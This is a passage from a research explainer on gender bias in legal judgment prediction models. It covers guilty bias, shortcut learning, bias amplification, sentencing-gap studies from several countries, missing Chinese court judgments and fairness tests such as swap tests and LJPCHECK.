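The last factor was 0.91 in their data, on a scale where 1 means that changing the cues moves the estimated probability of being male from 0 to 1. So if the alteration created a two-point gap between men's and women's scores, it added about 1.8 points to the gap in the predictions. When *b* reached 2.5, the top fifth of applicants contained almost no women. The models had no separate field for gender and picked it up from the text.

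Models trained on the unaltered admissions scores favoured women by 0.64 points, with a margin of 0.56, even though those scores showed no significant gender difference once Isley and colleagues took qualifications into account. They suggest that the text representation missed some relevant qualifications that correlated with gender, so the models used gender as a stand-in for them. Models with more information, including about past student performance, showed almost no bias. The same mechanism produces the bias in the invented robbery dataset, though there it affects sentencing rather than admissions. Given the margin, the effect in the admissions models could be very small.

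Isley and colleagues warn that label bias and missing information often look the same in practice. Their example is Amazon's internal hiring model, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". A model could have learned this penalty from fair decisions if its input left out job-relevant facts that correlated with gender, although the usual explanation is that past recruiters were biased.

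The same ambiguity would arise with robbery. A 7.2-month gap between men's and women's sentences could arise because men caused more harm and judges were impartial, or because judges gave women 7.2 months less for the same harm. Comparing men and women who caused the same harm would distinguish the two explanations. That requires records that describe the harm well enough, which is the main difficulty for studies of real sentencing gaps.

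### When nearly every outcome is the same

Outcome imbalance, where one result dominates the data, can distort a model without involving gender. The most striking example in criminal judgment prediction is the dominance of guilty verdicts. In *Beyond Guilt*, Kepu Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *LJPCHECK*, pointed out that the existing datasets, including CAIL2018, contained only guilty verdicts. Models trained on them assigned a charge to every input. One Chinese legal language model, for instance, predicted convictions for a defendant who had acted in self-defence and for another who was too young to be criminally responsible.

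Researchers now call this tendency guilty bias. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested for it on 3,412 real acquittals from South Korean courts. One model used the method from *Beyond Guilt*, which trains on equal numbers of guilty cases and artificially written innocent ones. It wrongly predicted guilt in 82.93% of the acquittals. Jeong and Lee attribute guilty bias to the lack of acquittals and to the way descriptions in judgments follow the prosecution's account, but they did not test these causes separately.

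The paper's remedy has a language model play a defence lawyer who objects at each stage of the reasoning, and it reduced the error to 16.69%. But on a set of Chinese cases, the system acquitted 33.93% of guilty defendants with the lawyer, up from 3.93% without it. Much of the improvement seems to come from making the system more reluctant to convict anyone.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, tested whether the prediction depends on the evidence. (This is Yimeng Wang's group, not the one that compared theft and fraud sentences.) They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, and the other case changes a single decisive condition so that the facts no longer establish it. For a further test, they reduced each of 1,150 cases in which the charge was established to a bare statement that the defendant was accused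 of the offence.

Qwen3-8B-Base, a general-purpose language model, classified the charge as established in 97.7% of the full descriptions and 93.8% of the bare accusations, which contained no evidence. After fine-tuning on the pairs, half of them established and half not, the model achieved an F1 score of 98.9% on held-out pairs, but it classified the charge as established in 100% of the bare accusations.

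The model had evidently learned something about how the pairs were made instead of what proof requires. In many pairs, the innocent version contains an added fact, such as an attack by the victim or a psychiatric assessment. A model that convicts unless it finds such a fact would do very well on the pairs, but it would also convict on any bare accusation. Wang and colleagues regard shortcut learning as a possible explanation but did not identify the shortcut. Their method of editing the model's parameters lowered the figure for bare accusations to 10.3%, while the model still accepted 86.1% of the full descriptions.

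These results do not prove that the shortage of acquittals in court data causes a bias toward guilty verdicts. The original Qwen model had general training, and a tendency to answer "yes" would produce similar figures. The fine-tuned model shows that equal numbers of each outcome are not enough to make a model use the evidence.

If every defendant in the data is guilty, knowing a defendant's gender does not help predict guilt, so this imbalance alone does not create a link between gender and guilt. It can still produce a model that convicts everyone, which does more harm to the group with the larger share of innocent defendants.

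### Is gender a shortcut?

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers an alternative to the causal definition of a shortcut. It divides the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature adds information about the outcome beyond what the core feature provides in the training data, but not in the new cases the model is later used on.

Whether gender is a shortcut under this definition depends on how the link arose. A gap that appeared by chance among 100 women is one, since it will not recur in new cases. So is a gap created by selection, if people apply the model to the kinds of case that the filter removed. Uneven harm does not make gender a shortcut as long as men do more harm and descriptions remain incomplete, because gender will still improve predictions. Nor does label bias, as long as judges keep treating men and women differently.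 In both situations the model's use of gender may be legally objectionable, but testing its accuracy on future judgments would not reveal it.

The link from uneven harm also becomes a shortcut if behaviour changes. Khani and Liang studied what happens when two groups that used to differ become alike. A model without access to group membership immediately treats them equally on average, but a model that uses it carries forward the old difference, which fades only as new data outnumber the old. With one batch of old cases and nine equally large batches of new ones, roughly a tenth of the original gap remains.

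*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that early training picks up a spurious feature faster than the core feature if the spurious one is frequent and has the stronger signal. In image experiments, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a spurious feature was easier to learn the more closely it correlated with the right answer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for another simple network, that when this correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature.

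Gender in the invented robbery data is far less extreme, since its correlation with serious harm is only about 0.18, where 1 is perfect. Gender may be easy to read from the text, which would help a model learn it early, but it predicts the sentence only weakly. These theorems therefore give no reason to expect a model to sentence by gender alone and ignore the injury. They fit better with the milder outcome in the calculation, where the model relies mostly on harm and adds a few months for men.

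The effect can be large when the correlation is strong. In an older experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large, after adding a strip of coloured noise whose colour strongly correlated with the answer. The networks were right 93.7% of the time on images with the same correlation and 71.7% of the time on images without it. Accuracy was 38.0% for the worst combination of colour and digit.

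### Can a model exaggerate the gap in its data?

A model might do more than reproduce the difference between men and women. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with the automated scoring of work by learners of English, defines bias amplification as:

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the training data

A positive result means the model exaggerates the existing gap. In the invented dataset, the best predictions average 50.4 months for men and 43.2 months for women, exactly as in the data, so the amplification is zero even though the model uses gender.

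The result can be different if the model must choose between fixed answers, as models that sort prison terms into bands do. Suppose the descriptions are right only 65% of the time, and the model must predict whichever of 60 or 36 months is more likely. Among men whose cases are described as serious, 74% of the cases were serious, so the model predicts 60 months. Among women whose cases are described as serious, only 44% were, so it predicts 36. The model therefore predicts 60 months for 53% of men and no women, a gap of 53 percentage points. The gap in the data was 30 points, since 60% of men and 30% of women received 60 months.

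Even then, amplification is not inevitable. If the descriptions are right 80% of the time, the same procedure gives 60 months to 56% of men and 38% of women. The gap shrinks to 18 points because the descriptions are reliable enough to outweigh the difference between the groups.

This agrees with a 2022 finding by Hall and colleagues, summarised in *Position* (2026), that amplification occurs mainly when a model can recognise a person's group more easily than the category it is meant to predict. That condition plausibly holds for robbery, where gender is probably easier to recognise than the severity of an injury. Hall and colleagues also found that amplification was greater in overconfident models and was linked to model capacity.

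Bachoc and colleagues use the term more broadly, for training that favours the majority's pattern over the minority's. By the formula above, their stereotypical predictor would reduce the gap in the invented data from 7.2 months to 2.5, because it gives women nearly the same sentences as men. Both uses describe a real problem, but a claim that a sentencing model "amplifies bias" could mean either that it widens the gap between men and women or that it fits women's cases badly.

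Hall and colleagues studied classifiers in controlled settings. For large language models, *Position* notes a lack of studies measuring how data imbalance leads to bias in the finished model. These models go through several stages of training, and each stage could strengthen the link, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

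## What do court records show about gender and sentences?

In most of the court records researchers have studied, women receive shorter sentences than men. The gap usually shrinks when researchers compare similar cases, and it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from judges. There is little evidence on robbery, partly because few robbery defendants are women.

### Robbery

According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Robbery Offenses*, American federal courts sentenced 1,233 people for robbery in fiscal year 2025, and 95% of them were men, so only about 60 were women. The average sentence was 108 months, but the Commission does not give separate averages for men and women. It reports that women sentenced that year averaged 33 months, but that figure covers all federal crimes and so is not comparable with the robbery average.

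In their robbery example, Chen and colleagues assume that men get longer terms because they cause more serious damage. In the federal cases, judges increased the sentence for a weapon or a death threat much more often (62% of cases) than for bodily injury (17%). In addition, 41% of the robbers had a conviction under section 924(c), which punishes carrying, brandishing or firing a gun during a violent crime. Their sentences averaged 160 months, compared with 72 for the others. If only 21% of the women had this conviction, their average sentence would be about 18 months below the overall average, even if judges treated everyone alike.

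Overall percentages like these mostly describe men. For instance, judges reduced the sentence for a minor role for only about 37 of the 1,233 robbers (3%), but such reductions could still be common among the 60 women.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Public Safety Impact of Women's Sentencing* (2025) summarises results from a random sample of 7,700 people convicted in Texas in 1991, 12% of them women. Women convicted of violent crimes were as likely as men to go to prison, but men's sentences were 4.5 years longer. For property and drug crimes, men were two to three times as likely to go to prison, and their sentences were two to three years longer. The comparison for violent crime is rough because the category combines robbery with other offences, so the men and women in it may have committed different crimes.

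Most of the prediction datasets come from China. Wang and colleagues compared men's and women's cases there for nine crimes, but not for robbery. The studies below do not isolate robbery either, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

### How large is the gap in similar cases?

Comparing the average sentences of men and women is misleading if they commit different crimes or have different criminal records, and both differences are common. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that men in the federal system had more extensive criminal histories than women. In *Female Drug Abusers, Narcotics Offenders, and Legal Punishment in China*, Liang, Lu and Taylor (2009) found that male and female drug traffickers tended to take part in the crime in different ways.

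Researchers usually account for such differences with regression. They fit a formula like the simplified rule for robbery sentences to all the cases, adding other recorded factors (controls) such as criminal record and type of offence. The weight on gender is the estimated sentencing gap between a man and a woman who are alike in all those factors.

Lighthouse Reports worked with the broadcaster NRK to analyse Norwegian district court cases from 2022 and 2023, and describes the analysis in *Norway’s criminal justice system is regularly hailed as a model*. The journalists excluded rare offences, which left 5,224 cases. They controlled for the sections of the criminal code, aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and characteristics of the defendant and the judge, such as age and income. The gaps they report are among defendants sentenced to prison.

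In *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant analysed 72,943 drug trafficking cases from US federal courts and 2,116 shoplifting cases from magistrates' courts in England and Wales. They estimated each sentencing gap twice. The first estimate controlled only for facts that the judge could not easily influence, such as the type of drug or the value of the stolen goods. The second also controlled for matters of judgement, such as the seriousness of the offence or whether the defendant showed remorse.

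| Study | Cases | Gap with fewer controls | Gap with more controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse Reports | Various offences, Norway | Women's terms 35 days shorter (no controls) | 24 days, or 8.7%, shorter |
| Pina-Sánchez and colleagues | Drug trafficking, US federal courts | Women's terms 42% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Pina-Sánchez and colleagues | Shoplifting, England and Wales | Men's odds of custody 54% higher | 38% higher |

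The odds of custody are the probability of receiving a custodial sentence, immediate or suspended, divided by the probability of avoiding one. In terms of probability, men were 26% to 37% more likely than women to receive a custodial sentence. The American figures call for some caution because that analysis was about race and included gender only as a control, so the researchers did not choose the other variables with the gender gap in mind.

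### Why more controls do not always give a better answer

Pina-Sánchez and colleagues argue that whether adding controls improves an estimate of gender bias depends on who decided the facts behind those controls. For example, if women show remorse more often than men, researchers should control for it, because remorse is a lawful reason for a shorter sentence. But if judges find women's remorse more convincing, the same control hides part of the unequal treatment. Researchers cannot tell from court records which of these is happening.

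For the shoplifting cases, the researchers counted 20 such factors, which gives more than a million possible sets of controls. They tested 100 of these sets, chosen at random. In 95% of them, men's odds of custody were between 34% and 58% higher than women's. Controlling for the number of previous convictions changed the estimated gap most, lowering it by 15.2 percentage points. Even this count is partly a matter of judgement, since the guidelines tell magistrates to count only convictions relevant to the new offence.

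The same difficulty affects prediction models, because the court's own account of the facts may already reflect how the judge saw the defendant.

Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, compared men and women arrested for the same offence and with similar criminal records, and found that the gap in sentence length averaged over 60% in women's favour. Women were also more likely to avoid charges or conviction, and convicted women were twice as likely as convicted men to avoid prison. Starr argues that other studies found smaller gaps because they controlled for the results of charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding, where much of the difference arises.

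A model trained on judgments would learn only part of this gap. People who avoided charges are missing from its data, and a woman who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence is recorded as having committed only that offence. The model might then predict similar terms for men and women on the same charge, even if they had been charged differently for the same conduct.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Researchers can control only for what the records contain. Lighthouse Reports gives the example of theft, where women may steal less valuable goods than men convicted under the same section. The Norwegian data do not include the value of the goods, so a sentencing gap caused by that difference would look like leniency towards women.

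One response is to ask how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole gap. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues did this for shoplifting with a measure called the E-value. It depends on the risk ratio (RR), which here is men's probability of custody divided by women's:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Their lower estimate of 1.26 has an E-value of 1.84. To account for that estimate, an unrecorded factor would have to be 84% more common among men and also raise the probability of custody by 84%. They consider this unlikely and conclude that there is evidence of direct discrimination against men, provided that unrecorded facts such as dangerousness have little influence on shoplifting sentences.

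The conclusion is less secure than the 1.84 suggests, because the 1.26 is itself uncertain. The margin of error extends down to a 4% gap in the odds, which has an E-value of only about 1.2. A fairly weak unrecorded factor could therefore make the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The result is also hard to apply to robbery because shoplifting rarely involves violence, while the severity of an injury or the use of a weapon can add years to a robbery sentence. In the invented robbery dataset, serious harm was twice as common in men's cases as in women's. An unrecorded difference that large would exceed the 84% in the shoplifting analysis.

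Controlling for the seriousness of the offence can itself make a comparison misleading. If men tend to commit more serious offences than women, and poor people more serious ones than rich people, then among defendants with equally serious offences, the women will tend to be poorer than the men. Lighthouse Reports found that poorer defendants received longer sentences in Norway, so ignoring income could hide some of the leniency towards women. The Norwegian analysis controlled for income, but the only personal characteristics in the shoplifting data were gender and age.

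### What is known about the Chinese data?

Using CAIL2018, Wang and colleagues trained one model on men's cases and another on women's for each crime, and measured how far the two disagreed about the same test cases. They compared this with the disagreement among seven models, each trained on cases from a different region. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' predictions, on a scale where 1 equals the spread of the real sentences.

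For theft, the disagreement was 0.220 for gender and 0.376 for region. For drug trafficking, it was 0.182 for gender and 0.487 for region. Wang and colleagues concluded that gender made much less difference than region and that sentencing was rarely biased by gender.

Part of the difference arises because two predictions have a smaller standard deviation, on average, than seven drawn from the same distribution. If the models' predictions varied at random, the figure for two models would be about 36% lower than for seven. The theft figure is 41% lower, so most of that difference could come from the number of models. The drug trafficking figure is 63% lower, which is stronger support for the conclusion.

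The measure is also very noisy. When Wang and colleagues randomly divided one region's theft cases into seven groups, the resulting models' predictions still differed by 0.262. The measure is a standard deviation, which has no sign, so it does not show whether men or women received longer terms. Even a real difference in predictions would not prove unequal treatment, since the case descriptions might omit differences between men's and women's crimes.

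### Why might women receive shorter sentences?

One explanation is the chivalry hypothesis, which says that police, prosecutors and judges punish women less because they see them as mothers and carers, or as too weak for violence. *Report on the relevance of gender and other sensitive characteristics* (Tsvetilova, 2025) traces this hypothesis to the 1950s.

The most direct evidence for leniency towards women comes from an experiment with judges at China's National Judges College. *Sex Disparities in Sentencing and Judges’ Beliefs* (2022) describes how researchers gave judges written cases, varied the defendant's sex and asked for a recommended sentence. Judges were significantly more lenient towards women accused of homicide. Differences in defendants' behaviour cannot explain this, because the researchers controlled the facts. However, judges may decide differently when sentencing a real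 person, and the result may not hold for other crimes, such as robbery.

Zhuchkova and Kazun also found that women tended to receive more lenient sentences in 20,531 Russian homicide decisions. The judge's gender made no significant difference to women's sentences, although male judges were generally tougher on men. This fits poorly with the idea that male judges in particular protect women. Courts also punished killings of partners and relatives less severely than killings of strangers. If women who kill are more likely than men to kill someone close to them, that would explain part of the gap between men's and women's average sentences.

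Tsvetilova also describes the "evil woman" hypothesis, which predicts harsher punishment for women whose crimes violate expectations of femininity, especially violent crimes. The results for homicide in China and Russia, and for violent crime in Texas, do not suggest that courts generally punish violent women more severely than violent men. The hypothesis could still hold for some women, for example if judges are lenient only towards those who fit feminine stereotypes.

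Caring for children or other relatives is another possible reason for the gender gap. In the shoplifting data, being a primary carer reduced the odds of custody by 83%, though with a very wide margin of error. Magistrates recorded it for only 2% of defendants, or about 40 people. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for it, so recorded caring responsibilities cannot explain most of the gap. Magistrates might have considered caring responsibilities without recording them. If fact descriptions omit these responsibilities, a prediction model could use gender as a proxy for them.

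Women might also play smaller parts in crimes. Liang and colleagues' findings on drug trafficking make this plausible. In American drug cases, the gap fell from 42% to 23% after controls for factors including the offender's role and criminal history, so role's contribution to the fall is unclear. Judges and prosecutors also decide who counts as a minor participant, and gender may affect that decision. In shoplifting cases, the defendant's role had no clear effect on custody.

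Finally, the difference may arise before the case reaches a judge, as Starr found. In American robbery cases, the choice to bring a gun charge under section 924(c) could have a large effect. Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, including decisions not to prosecute, along with information about the suspects. Comparing men and women in such data could show whether prosecutors drop women's cases more often, at least among published decisions.

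### "Typical" and "fair" judges in Cook County

In *Identifying biases in legal data*, Sargent and Weber (2021) used prediction models to look for unequal treatment in records from Cook County, Illinois. For narcotics and theft cases, they predicted whether prosecutors reduced the charge in a plea bargain and whether the defendant got a "free bond", meaning release before trial without paying bail. They did not study prison terms or robbery. They had between 12,363 and 35,002 cases, depending on the offence and outcome.

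Their "typical judge" is a model trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the recorded decisions. It uses seven features: the act and section of the law, the title and class of the charge, the defendant's age, the judge and the law enforcement agency. The "fair judge" is a model trained on the same data with an added constraint. Sargent and Weber tried three:

- *demographic parity*: the model must predict the favourable outcome equally often for each group;
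- *equal opportunity*: among people who really received the favourable outcome, the model must predict it equally often for each group;
- *equalized odds*: the same must also hold among people who did not receive it.

Sargent and Weber then compared how differently the two kinds of model treated the groups. In theft cases, one "typical judge" model predicted charge reductions at rates that differed by 12.1 percentage points between groups. The gap was 3.1 points for a "fair judge" model trained for demographic parity. These gaps reflect both race and gender, and Sargent and Weber do not report them for gender alone.

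In the court records, men and women of the same race received charge reductions at almost the same rate: 48% of Black men and 49% of Black women, and 51% of white men and 52% of white women. The gap was much larger for free bonds, which went to 62% of Black men but 49% of Black women, and to 64% of white men but 53% of white women. These percentages do not control for other factors, so they do not prove that judges treated women worse. But they show that women do not get better outcomes at every stage of every system.

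The difference between a typical and a fair judge does not measure discrimination. Demographic parity requires equal rates even if one group faces more serious charges. Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded decisions as correct, so they cannot fix label bias. The models also had no information about criminal records, which could explain some of the gap between groups.

Sargent and Weber suggested, based on their results, that the large number of Black men in the data contributed to the bias, but their experiment did not test this. They balanced the data by discarding cases with the more common outcome, which equalises the numbers of favourable and unfavourable decisions but not the numbers of men and women, or of Black and white defendants.

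### Which Chinese judgments are missing?

The gaps above describe only the cases in each dataset, and some cases are never included. In China, the Supreme People's Court's rules, in Dui Hua's English text, require courts to publish criminal judgments online promptly. In practice, publication has always been incomplete, and the share published has varied widely. The South China Morning Post reports a researcher's estimate that China Judgments Online had 75.87% of criminal judgments from 2018 but only 8.32% of those from 2022.

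The court's own figures for all types of case also show a steep fall in published judgments. Courts uploaded 19.2 million in 2020, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.1 million in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top court pledges more transparency after sharp drop*. Publication has since partly recovered, to over 8.1 million judgments from January to November 2024 (Global Times, *Over 8.1 million new judgment documents published online in Jan-Nov in 2024*, 2024) and almost 11 million in 2025 (Supreme People's Court Monitor, *2026 Supreme People’s Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026).

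Courts have also removed judgments after publishing them. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) used a copy of 42 million cases published between 2014 and 2018 to identify criminal cases that later disappeared. It found that a few sensitive cases could lead officials to remove every case involving a type of crime, even though most were routine. More than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared between 2020 and 2021, according to the China Data Lab's *Missing Cases in China's Courts*. Officials seem to have removed judgments partly for ad hoc reasons, including concern about the courts' image and fear of copycat crimes.

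These later removals do not affect judgments already in CAIL2018, but they make Wang and colleagues' work harder to repeat, because finding the defendants' gender required matching each case with its original online record. Courts also began to remove judges' names and case numbers from published rulings. The Supreme People's Court has ordered them to stop, as Caixin Global reported in *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026).

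New datasets are more exposed to the problem. *ChJGBench* (2026), a collection of Chinese judgments for testing language models, lists possible selection bias from unpublished cases among its limitations. After publication fell, the court promised more transparency and said that courts must publish all rulings that could warn or educate the public. Cases chosen for that purpose may not be typical.

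If the unpublished sentences for women were on average 12 months shorter than the published ones, the published average for women would be about 3 months too high at the 2018 level of publication and about 11 months too high at the 2022 level. If the same were true of men's sentences, both averages would be too high, but the gap between them would still be correct. The gap is misleading only when the omissions affect men and women differently.

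No published study appears to have tested whether the cases missing from public court records differ by the defendant's gender. Liebman and colleagues show that omissions vary by offence, which can change the proportion of women in a dataset covering many crimes. But leaving out every case of some other crime would not distort a comparison of men and women who committed robbery. To know whether that comparison is distorted, one would need to know whether the omission of robbery cases depends on the robber's gender or on something related to it, such as the harm caused.

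Norway offers a partial comparison. The journalists there obtained 9,019 of the 18,449 relevant verdicts, about half. Oslo's district court had investigated its own failure to publish many verdicts and found no systematic bias in which ones were missing. A similar investigation in China that recorded defendants' gender would help settle the question.

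## How are trained models tested for gender bias, and what was found?

Court records show how judges sentenced men and women, but researchers have to test a model trained on those records to learn how it uses gender. They can edit the references to gender in a fact description and see whether the prediction changes, or they can compare the model's predictions for men and women using unedited descriptions. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

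### Changing only the stated gender

In a swap test, a researcher changes only the defendant's stated gender in a fact description and runs the model on both versions. If the model predicts 50 months for a male robber and 46 for a female one, the change of gender caused the four-month difference. Unrecorded differences between men's and women's cases do not affect the comparison, because both versions describe the same case.

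The swap test is a simpler variant of counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. *From Arraignment to Resolution* explains that the strict form of this idea requires a complete causal diagram. In the robbery example, the man might have been weaker and done less harm if he had been born a woman, so the strict form would have to change the harm along with the gender. The swap test leaves the harm unchanged, which suits sentencing because courts punish the harm a robber actually did.

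A single pair proves little, because a model may also react to a bracket or a comma. Over many pairs, a researcher can calculate two figures:

failure rate = pairs with different predictions / all pairs

mean difference = average of (prediction for a man − prediction for a woman)

The failure rate measures sensitivity to the edit, not bias. If a model adds two months to the sentences of half the men and subtracts two months from those of the other half, its failure rate is 100% but its mean difference is zero. A model that adds one month to every man's sentence has the same failure rate but is biased against men. The direction may also vary by crime, and an overall average would not show this.

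The edit has to be thorough as well. Deleting the word "female" achieves little if the text still contains "she" or "her husband".

### Comparing predictions for men and women

Other common tests use real cases without editing them:

- *Error by group*: the model should be about equally accurate for men and women. Chalkidis and colleagues define fairness this way, and applied the test to Chinese criminal cases in their experiments on remedies.
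- *Calibration by group*: predictions should be right on average for men and for women taken separately.
Demographic parity and equalised odds, which Sargent and Weber imposed on their "fair judge" models, can also serve as tests, but they need a yes-or-no prediction. For prison terms, a researcher has to choose a threshold, such as 48 months, and call anything above it a long term. Departures from the two standards are then gaps, which El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, define in a way that carries over to sentencing:

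demographic parity gap = |share of men with a long predicted term − share of women with one|

The equalised odds gap is the larger of two figures for the same difference, one calculated among people who actually received a long term and the other among those who did not.

These tests give conflicting results even in the invented robbery dataset, where the judges are impartial. The table compares a model whose descriptions show the harm clearly with two models whose descriptions indicate it correctly 80% of the time. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

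| Test | Harm clear | Harm unclear, gender ignored | Harm unclear, gender used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test: extra months for a man | 0 | 0 | 4.2 or 5.4 |
| Typical error in months, men / women | 0 / 0 | 9.5 / 10.0 | 9.5 / 9.1 |
| Average prediction minus average sentence, men / women | 0 / 0 | −0.5 / +4.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 30 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| Equalised odds gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |

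The model with clear information about harm predicts every sentence correctly without using gender, yet it has the largest demographic parity gap because the men's robberies were more serious. The model that uses gender fails the swap test but is perfectly calibrated. The last two models have the same equalised odds results because they predict more than 48 months for exactly the same cases, so this threshold hides the four or five months that gender adds.

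*Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, notes that a model cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. It also cites a 2016 finding by Skeem and colleagues that treating female convicts like male ones may lead a model to overpredict women's reoffending. The gender-blind model in the table similarly overpredicts women's terms.

Error, calibration and equalised odds all use past sentences as the right answers. Suppose judges take six months off every woman's sentence and a model reproduces this exactly. The model has zero error for both groups, perfect calibration and no equalised odds gap. The demographic parity gap is still 30 points, as it was with impartial judges, so only the swap test detects the six-month reduction.

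### What happened when researchers edited the defendant's gender?

Zhang and colleagues built *LJPCHECK* using functional testing, a software engineering method for checking whether a program does particular things correctly. They wrote 10,800 test cases for 23 kinds of behaviour and ran them on five models trained on a smaller version of CAIL2018.

The gender test used 500 real cases. In the paper's overview, the edit replaces the defendant's gender, but in the detailed instructions it adds or removes it, as with "female" in the case of Kou, the driver. A model failed if its prediction changed at all. The table gives the failure rates for prison terms on this test and four others.

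| Model | Gender | Name | Time of crime | Robbery | Exemption from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPJUDGE | 3.1% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 30.0% | 94.9% |
| Lawformer | 16.1% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| NeurJudge | 18.6% | 22.0% | 29.0% | 43.2% | 95.9% |
| Dependent-T5 | 2.8% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 32.5% | 89.3% |
| Rformer | 14.6% | 11.1% | 26.6% | 34.5% | 78.3% |

Editing the gender changed the predicted term in 14 of 500 cases for Dependent-T5 and 93 of 500 for NeurJudge. Predicted charges were more stable, with failure rates between 2.6% and 9.4%.

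Replacing a name with a placeholder changed the term more often than editing the gender did in four of the five models, and so did replacing the time of the crime. Although a name may reveal gender, the time of a crime does not, so much of the sensitivity to gender could be the same general instability that makes a model's prediction change with the time. Zhang and colleagues found that each model's failure rate varied so much between the fairness tests that it was hard to conclude there was any obvious bias.

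The test could hardly have revealed a bias, because it did not record whether the longer term went to the man or the woman. If NeurJudge's 93 changes were random, about half would give the man the longer term. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 57 of the 93 changes gave the longer term to the same gender, or at least 12 of the 14 for Dependent-T5. The failure rate also counts a change of one month the same as a change of five years.

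The design has another weakness if researchers only added or removed the defendant's gender. Most defendants in the training data are men, so a model may treat a defendant of unstated gender much like a man. Deleting "male" would then change little, even if the model gave women much shorter terms. Any pronouns left in the text would further weaken the edit.

A low failure rate does not mean that a model is fair, because the model may just respond weakly to small edits, including ones that ought to matter. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the fact that a defendant had surrendered voluntarily, the predicted term should have risen. Dependent-T5, which had the lowest failure rate for gender, got this wrong in 59.0% of cases, while NeurJudge, which had the highest, got it wrong in 34.8%. For repeat offending, the error rates were 72.9% and 40.6%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that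 a model sensitive to the details that affect sentencing may unavoidably be sensitive to irrelevant ones too.

They also retrained Rformer on nearly eight times as much data. Its failure rate on the gender test fell from 5.4% to 2.0% for charges, but only from 14.6% to 13.5% for prison terms. On the test for time of the crime, the failure rate for prison terms fell more, from 26.6% to 18.6%. This pattern is consistent with the larger dataset removing some random instability but leaving a real link between gender and sentence, though two versions of one model are weak evidence.

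### Did the models recognise a robbery?

The robbery tests checked whether a model could apply Article 263 to 500 short descriptions, each written from a template. They did not vary gender. In one description, the defendant grabs the victim's neck, threatens him with a knife and takes goods worth 3,000 yuan. The templates include details that might lead a model to predict a different offence, such as intentional injury.

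A predicted prison term passed if it fell anywhere in the right statutory range, which is three to ten years for an ordinary robbery. Even so, the five models predicted a term outside the range in 30.0% to 45.0% of cases and got the charge wrong in 23.0% to 41.3%.

These failures matter because, as in the invented dataset, gender improves a model's predictions more when the model is poor at assessing the harm. But the templates are only a sentence or two long, and the models were trained on real judgments, so they may assess harm from a full fact description better than these results suggest.

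The exemption tests concern an imbalance in outcomes. Under Article 37 of the Criminal Law, a court can convict someone of a minor crime without imposing a penalty. Zhang and colleagues collected 200 such cases, for which the right prediction is zero months. The models got 78.3% to 98.7% of them wrong. Exempted defendants made up only 6.4% of the training cases, and Zhang and colleagues think the models may have learned that a conviction always brings a penalty.

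The scoring probably explains part of the result. These models estimate the prison term as a number, and predicting one month for an exempt defendant counts as a failure just as predicting five years does. The finding does not apply directly to women, although they are about equally rare, at 8% of the training cases in Chalkidis and colleagues' subset. A model has to learn exemption as a separate answer, but it can predict many women's sentences well from what it learned about men, because both fall in the same range.

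### Virtual judges for men and women

Instead of editing descriptions, Wang and colleagues compared the separate models described earlier, which they call "virtual judges". Their measure, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient or LInCo, starts by standardising each prediction:

F = (predicted term − mean real term) / standard deviation of real terms

For each case, the disagreement among *K* judges is the standard deviation of their standardised predictions:

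S = √[ ((F₁ − F̄)² + … + (F_K − F̄)²) / K ]

F̄ is the average of the *K* predictions, and LInCo is the average of S over all test cases. With two judges, S is half the distance between their predictions, so the score of 0.220 for theft means that the men's judge and the women's judge differed, on average, by 0.44 standard deviations of the real sentences.

The table gives the scores for all nine crimes, none of them robbery, and the number of cases in each group.

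| Crime | Gender score | Region score | Gender ÷ region | Cases per gender | Cases per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking | 0.182 | 0.487 | 0.37 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Providing venues for drug users | 0.338 | 0.870 | 0.39 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Traffic offences | 0.251 | 0.553 | 0.45 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraud | 0.216 | 0.457 | 0.47 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Possession of illegal drugs | 0.258 | 0.541 | 0.48 | 3,031 | 500 |
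| Disrupting public service | 0.353 | 0.725 | 0.49 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.351 | 0.698 | 0.50 | 1,740 | 1,000 |
| Theft | 0.220 | 0.376 | 0.59 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Intentional injury | 0.163 | 0.274 | 0.59 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

### Does gender really matter less than region?

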